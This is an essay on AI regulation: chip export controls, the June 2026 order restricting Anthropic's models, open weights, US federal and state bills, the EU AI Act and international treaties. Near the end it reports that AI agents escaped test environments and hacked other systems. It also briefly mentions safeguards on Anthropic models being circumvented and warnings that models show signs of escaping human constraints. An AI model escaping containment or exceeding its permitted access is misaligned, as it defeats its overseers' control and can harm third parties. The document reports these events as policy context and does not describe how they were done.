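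DeepSeek put the rental cost of the chips used to train V3 at about $5.6 million, which excluded staff, earlier research and experiments. After it released R1, a model trained to reason step by step, in January 2025, investors concluded that frontier AI might need far fewer chips than they had thought, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in one day.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and that its cost was roughly in line with the usual decline in costs. He cited reports that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, some of them bought legally before the rules tightened or under exceptions. He expected the most capable models of 2026 and 2027 to need millions of chips, and thought well-enforced controls could keep China from getting that many.

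Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, saw the same events as proof that the controls had failed. In May 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% and that the controls had given Chinese chipmakers drive and government support. He told investors that China already had AI and that the question was whether it would run on American platforms. He still held this view in April 2026, when he called conceding the market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

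Both men's companies had money at stake. Later evidence favours Amodei's view that the controls hurt. In its December 2025 report on V3.2, DeepSeek wrote that the model had less world knowledge than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The *Financial Times* had reported that August that DeepSeek tried and failed to train a successor to R1 on Huawei's chips, then went back to Nvidia's. Amodei's hope of a long American lead looks less well founded, since the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind on general tests in December 2026. Distillation, which chip controls do not prevent, probably explains some of why the gap is so small.

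The imbalance in hardware is much larger than the gap between models. Gomes cites 2025 data from Epoch AI that put about three-quarters of the world's AI cluster performance in the United States and about 15% in China. The data cover only a minority of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners may disclose less, so China's share is uncertain. A cluster's location also doesn't always show who uses it, because a Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia.

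Smuggling adds to China's supply of AI chips. By December 2025, according to Gomes, the US Justice Department had broken up a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips in about seven months, using false shipping papers to hide their destination. At around $30,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips, more than twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

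Huawei's chips are the main substitute for Nvidia's. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the performance of each company's chips by the number it makes and put Huawei's total at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to improve a lot by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, because export controls restrict what it most needs in order to expand. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, goes on sale in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026).

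Dally's warning that customers would turn to other suppliers has nonetheless come partly true inside China. Deng (2026) reported in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* that the two companies were set to dominate China's AI server market as Nvidia retreated. So far this has given Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, but not technological leadership. An article in Just Security similarly argues that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and delays but can no longer determine who leads in AI.

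American export controls on chips have not been consistent. In August 2025 the government let Nvidia and AMD sell weaker chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the H200, a powerful Hopper chip, case by case, and it later approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to speed up the approvals.

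Beijing then held up the imports itself. About 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large shipments, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October, but its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping them. She did not explain why. Beijing left the chips in warehouses while Chinese companies were short of computing power, which suggests that it takes US control over chips seriously and is willing to accept shortages to escape it.

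Two days after Kress spoke, new American rules on rented compute took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the sender knows will provide a large amount of compute to a company headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already have such customers must get a licence within 90 days. Sellers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore (the country in Dally's hypothetical), Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the seller meets reporting conditions.

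The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 of them. A cluster like the one that trained DeepSeek V3 would be 2.7 times the limit. The rule makes data centres and chip sellers investigate who owns their customers, which is close to the "know your customer" duty that Smith and Blumenthal wanted in 2023. The rule is too recent for anyone to say how well it works.

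### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

A government can control access to AI models as well as chips. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 was open to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected users. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company reportedly prompted the letter by telling officials that researchers could get around the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence.

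The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, as Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes. Anthropic could not quickly check every user's nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

On 26 June a second letter exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners", but only for Mythos 5. The government withdrew the whole order on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026).

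The letter cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that permits interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for claiming such a risk, but they found no precedent for using it to restrict every foreigner in the world.

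The harder legal question was whether using a model counts as exporting it, since Anthropic's customers never received the weights. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the provider transfers no underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests the department did not already have it. A customer with employees in Canada sued, but the government withdrew the order before a court ruled. The November rule on rented compute mostly avoids the question, because it attaches the licence to the chips.

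Whether or not it was legal, the order is a counterexample to the argument that national regulation is futile. One government switched off a frontier model in every country at once, without a treaty, because the company that held the weights was within its jurisdiction. The order had no such effect on open-weight models abroad. According to an article in Lawfare, Zhipu released its open-weight model GLM-5.2 the day after the order and advertised it as available across borders.

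Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes the reversal as a sign that such restrictions are hard to sustain while comparable abilities are available elsewhere. That overstates how comparable they were, since AISI found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The government also gained the extra safeguards from those 18 days. The lasting harm may be that foreign customers now know they can lose access to an American model suddenly, which gives them a reason to prefer weights they can keep on their own machines.

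### Open weights and free speech

Export controls have never done much to restrict published weights. The January 2025 rule that created a category for model weights covered only closed models, and the November 2026 rule removed the category. An earlier article in Just Security argued that controls on open models would be porous. Khawam concludes that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. If so, the evidence so far suggests that those are the chips developers need for training, unpublished weights, and the hosted models that competitors distil, all of which come before publication.

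*Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that in July 2026 the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to its Entity List, which restricts what sellers may supply to them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that the government's complaint was about smuggled chips and fraudulent accounts, not open weights. The objection is fair against a ban on the models, but less so against sanctions on a company that bought smuggled chips.

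Beijing has more direct power over future Chinese releases. It proposed export controls on Chinese AI in October. Columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the supply, but was not doing so.

If Washington required American developers to get a licence before publishing weights, they would probably cite Bernstein. His case concerned source code, which programmers read and use to explain ideas to one another. Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) argues that weights are different because they work mainly as instructions for machines. Hardly anyone learns anything by reading billions of numbers. Another Lawfare article sets out the opposing view that a language model is built from expression and produces it,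 so courts should give it the strongest protection. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It argues that weights and outputs may have some constitutional protection, but that a chatbot's opinions are not well understood as messages from one person to another, and that many safety laws could survive a constitutional challenge.

Rozenshtein has the better argument about the file itself, but no court has settled it. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) therefore advises lawmakers to build free-speech protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights count as speech. Those protections might address the Bernstein panel's objections that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline, and that courts could not promptly review their decisions. Congress exempted decisions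 under the 2018 export law from the usual statutory route for challenging federal agencies, so a licence for publishing weights would probably need its own procedure for challenges.

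## Whether strict rules drive development abroad or spread abroad

Dally's third premise was that developers who could not build models in the United States would build them elsewhere. Strict rules have delayed products and kept a few out of Europe, but no leading developer has moved its research to another country to escape them. Some rules have instead spread abroad, because companies will accept a lot of regulation to sell in a large market.

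### The argument that China would win

Marcus writes in *The US and China want different things, right?* that the number one reason people give him for not regulating AI is that China would win. They argue that rules would slow American developers but not Chinese ones, so China would take the lead and the world would end up less safe. This worry is broader than Dally's because it doesn't depend on anyone leaving the country.

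President Trump made the argument on 21 May 2026, when he called off an executive order on testing advanced models hours before he was due to sign it. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody", and said he did not want to get in the way (Fortune, 2026). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had reportedly phoned him to warn that the order would hurt the country in the race (CGTN, 2026). Companies make the argument too. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, but in May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous".

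How much a rule slows developers depends on what it requires. The draft that Trump rejected would reportedly have asked companies to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). That is close to the 93-day lag that Raschka measured between the best closed and open-weight models in December. But a company waiting for a review can keep training its next model, so the wait would shorten its lead in released products more than its lead in research. The main cost would be lost revenue, which pays for later research.

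Marcus argues in *How China might crush the West in the race to AGI* that well-chosen rules can help a country compete. He cites environmental rules that encouraged electric cars, and a 1966 restriction on the US Army's use of fixed-wing aircraft, which presumably encouraged work on helicopters. He suggests that Chinese censorship might have a similar effect. Companies forced to keep chatbots in line with the Communist Party might invest in neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and facts, and so overtake Western companies that face no such pressure. He proposes that the West impose strong penalties for defamation and large-scale misinformation by chatbots.

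China's best models have not overtaken America's, and Chinese developers mostly handle censorship with filters and further training, so Marcus's mechanism has not worked as he described. Economists have studied the general idea since Michael Porter proposed it for environmental rules in 1991. They have found fairly good evidence that strict rules prompt some innovation, but much less evidence that the innovation covers the cost of complying. Marcus has a stronger case against the claim that regulation always holds an industry back. Chinese developers came within months of the American frontier while working under rules that were in some ways stricter than any in force in the United States.

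### China's own rules

China already has something close to the deployment licence that American senators have debated. Since August 2023, a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has generally had to pass a security assessment and file the service with the internet regulator. By March 2025, companies had done so for 346 services. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated text, images and sound, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

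These rules are a poor model for a safety licence because they mostly concern political content and exempt research and internal business use. They also apply to services offered in China rather than to publishing model weights, so Moonshot can register its chatbot at home and still release its weights worldwide. The Chinese government has encouraged such releases through its *Global AI Governance Action Plan*, which Premier Li Qiang presented in Shanghai in July 2025 and which supports open-source development alongside safety testing.

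Chinese officials have lately said more about severe AI risks. On 3 November 2026 the economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of a system. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. These statements don't show that Chinese companies will slow down, and Beijing has its own reasons to fear falling behind, but they are a reason not to base American policy on the assumption that China is indifferent to safety and will stay that way.

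The third step, that the lead would pass to China, is also uncertain because America has much more computing capacity, and a review of finished models would not change that. Distillation makes this step even less certain, because if Chinese developers learn partly from the outputs of American models, holding back an American release would also slow their progress.

Marcus replied to the last step that the United States also uses unreliable AI for surveillance, so Americans should not assume they would use it well. That is a fair criticism, but it does not address concerns about Chinese military power. The argument is weaker for accidents. If a model that its developer can't control would harm people everywhere, whether anyone has tested it matters more than which country builds it first, and a race leaves less time for tests.

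### How the argument changed American policy

Washington was more open to licensing in 2023. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated it for powerful models that year. President Biden's executive order that October required companies training models with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about the training and the results of their safety tests, but not to get permission. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

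Trump's allies then tried to block state AI laws. In June 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee proposed requiring states that wanted broadband funding to observe a ten-year moratorium on such laws (Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*). The full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Trump tried again with an executive order in December, and later asked Congress for one national standard instead of "fifty discordant ones" (The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep ‘lead’ over China*, 2026).

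Mythos, the Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, changed the administration's position. By early May 2026 the White House was preparing to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). But the China argument had weakened that plan by the time Trump signed the order on 2 June. Under the text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of hacking ability. The scheme is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing.

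Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two best models. After that, few companies could be confident that requests from Washington were voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 release to partners whose names it had shared with the government, and Altman wrote that the government had requested the limit. Officials cleared a broad launch by 8 July. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these steps amount to licensing without a statute, public standards or court review. The think tank leans Democratic and is critical of Trump, but Conner accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model. He objects that a president could use secret criteria to favour friends.

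Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the same steps threatened to slow American innovation and hand Chinese rivals a victory. The wait for GPT-5.6 was 12 days, a small part of even the shortest estimate of the lag. A longer or less predictable wait could do more damage, particularly with foreign customers.

The administration treated open weights differently. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the unpublished framework for the voluntary scheme, finished in August, says nothing in it restricts open models after release. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former Biden adviser, thought this might help Chinese open-source companies. That would run against Trump's aim in cutting back the policy, which was to stay ahead of China. In 2025, officials had also considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed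 the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with Trump in September 2026 on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January. The pledges are voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

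### The federal bills of late 2026

Congress went further than the White House. In June, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their narrower FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, would still have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. A Senate draft in September combined a similar override with a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

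By 4 December there were three main proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who tests models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan's revision) | independent organisations | evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
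| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | independent organisations | government approval before an advanced model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | government evaluators inside companies | government safety standards before internal or external use |

MONITOR comes closest to the licence that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed in 2023. SAFE would go further by making developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and by letting the regulator limit how fast a company's models gain abilities. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an outline published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs called the bill a floor that states could build on. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months. At the rate METR measured, the length of task that AI can do doubles five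 times in that period, to about 32 times as long.

The comparison by Hashim and colleagues doesn't mention foreign or open-weight models, which the three designs would not handle equally well. A duty to get approval before release would bind an American company that wanted to publish its weights, and it could delay or stop publication. Moonshot publishes from Beijing, so in practice the sanction would fall on American companies that host or use its model. SAFE's evaluators could work inside Anthropic's offices but would need the Chinese government's consent to work inside Moonshot's. FRONTIER's independent testers could download an open-weight model and test it without anyone's permission, though only after its release. The June draft applied only to developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, so a laboratory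 that gives its best models away might earn too little to be covered.

### California

A government can regulate a foreign company by requiring it to follow local rules in order to sell to residents. It can fine the company, seize its local assets, require a local representative or order app stores to drop the product. The company can't escape these rules by moving its head office, because its customers stay where they are. Blumenthal's example of aircraft certification works this way, and California's first attempt to regulate frontier AI took the same approach.

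California's SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 operations. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire auditors and be able to shut down every copy they controlled. The state's attorney general could have sued over harms such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage. In August 2024 OpenAI warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that it applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based, and that the technology industry had made the same prediction about the state's privacy law.

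Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He wrote that its focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. This was close to Smith's worry about the academic with a small virus-designing model. Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. He mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not base the veto on a threat by companies to leave.

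State legislators then shifted from liability to transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). SB 53, which Anthropic supported and Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects employees who raise concerns. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have kept their headquarters in California. This counts against the most sweeping predictions that AI companies would leave, but it doesn't show what SB 1047 would have done, because SB 53 costs much less to comply with. SB 53's approach did spread. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and the June draft in Congress used many of the same concepts.

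Companies sometimes relocate. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 as the US government was examining American investment in the company. But it was escaping a conflict between the US and Chinese governments rather than a safety rule. It also had no large training operation to move, because it built its product on other companies' models.

### The European Union

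The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the spread of EU rules to companies and countries outside the EU. She gave five conditions for it. The market must be large, regulators must have the capacity to enforce their rules, and politicians must want strict rules. The rules must also apply to something that can't easily move, such as consumers rather than investment. Finally, companies must find it cheaper or easier to follow one standard everywhere than to make a separate version for Europe.

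The EU, with about 450 million people, meets most of these conditions for AI. Its AI Act covers any provider that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models that pose systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the weights and report serious incidents. Open-source models are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk.

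Bradford's last condition is the doubtful one, because it is hard to train a separate model for each market but easy to restrict access by market. A company that tests a model for the EU has also tested the model it sells in Ohio, and anyone can read a safety framework published in Brussels. But the company can refuse European accounts. The Act will therefore probably influence how developers test and document models worldwide, while some products arrive late in Europe or not at all.

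Some companies have delayed or withheld AI products in the EU because of regulation. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after the United States, following questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. Apple held back its AI features from European iPhones in 2024 because of EU competition rules. Meta withheld models that handle images as well as text, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. None of these companies moved any research to do this. Most of the trouble came from privacy and competition law rather than the AI Act, though the effect on European customers is the same.

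In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary code of practice to help companies comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and no leading Chinese developer signed. A company that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act and show in another way that it does.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the Act's exemption for research covers such tests. If the Commission prevails, it will have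 some say over how American companies run experiments at home, a stronger Brussels effect than changes to product labels or paperwork.

The EU can do less against a company that does not need European customers. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the model's weights.

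Fear of falling behind has influenced the EU too. The European Commission dropped a proposed AI liability law in 2025 and that November proposed postponing the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Foreign governments are less likely to copy rules that the EU is postponing. South Korea nevertheless has a broad AI law, in force since January 2026, that shares the EU's emphasis on risk and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative.

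### International rules

Dally concluded that only common rules accepted by every major power would be effective. There are several ways to make such rules, and they need different amounts of agreement.

Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI wrote in May 2023 that the most advanced AI would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Its inspectors check that countries have not diverted nuclear material from civilian use. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but it can't close a plant, and five countries can veto the Council's response. An AI equivalent could count chips and inspect large data centres, but it would have much more trouble tracking copies of a model's weights.

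Civil aviation relies less on inspectors. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets minimum standards, and national regulators certify aircraft and airlines. The US aviation regulator checks whether other countries' authorities meet ICAO standards. If a country's authority does not, that country's airlines can't add routes to the United States. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for AI in 2023. An international body would certify countries rather than companies, and members would not import AI from uncertified countries or sell them specialised hardware. This would give outsiders a reason to join, but only if members control markets or chips that the outsiders want.

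A treaty among a few powers would be quicker to negotiate. The United States and China together have about nine-tenths of measured AI computing capacity, so they could limit most large training runs. Washington and Moscow agreed to limit nuclear missiles and allow inspections when they trusted each other very little. But missiles are easier to count than AI abilities, and other countries could catch up as training gets cheaper. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, but this was a statement of principle with no means of checking compliance.

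Recent declarations don't go much further. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share warnings about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China did not sign. Two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight.

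Even a strong treaty would need national law. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to make the banned conduct a crime for people under its jurisdiction, and the United States did so by an act of Congress in 1998. An AI treaty would likewise need a regulator in each country with the power to enter a data centre, demand test results and punish a company that lied. A government that waited for the treaty before creating one would at first be unable to keep its promises, and would have little experience of which tests were worth requiring.

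Dally could accept this and still say that national rules should come into force together, so that no country bears the burden alone. That is reasonable for burdensome limits, such as a cap on training, but much less persuasive for incident reports or safety tests. These cost little compared with training a frontier model, and China, California and the EU have each begun to require them in some form without waiting for the others.
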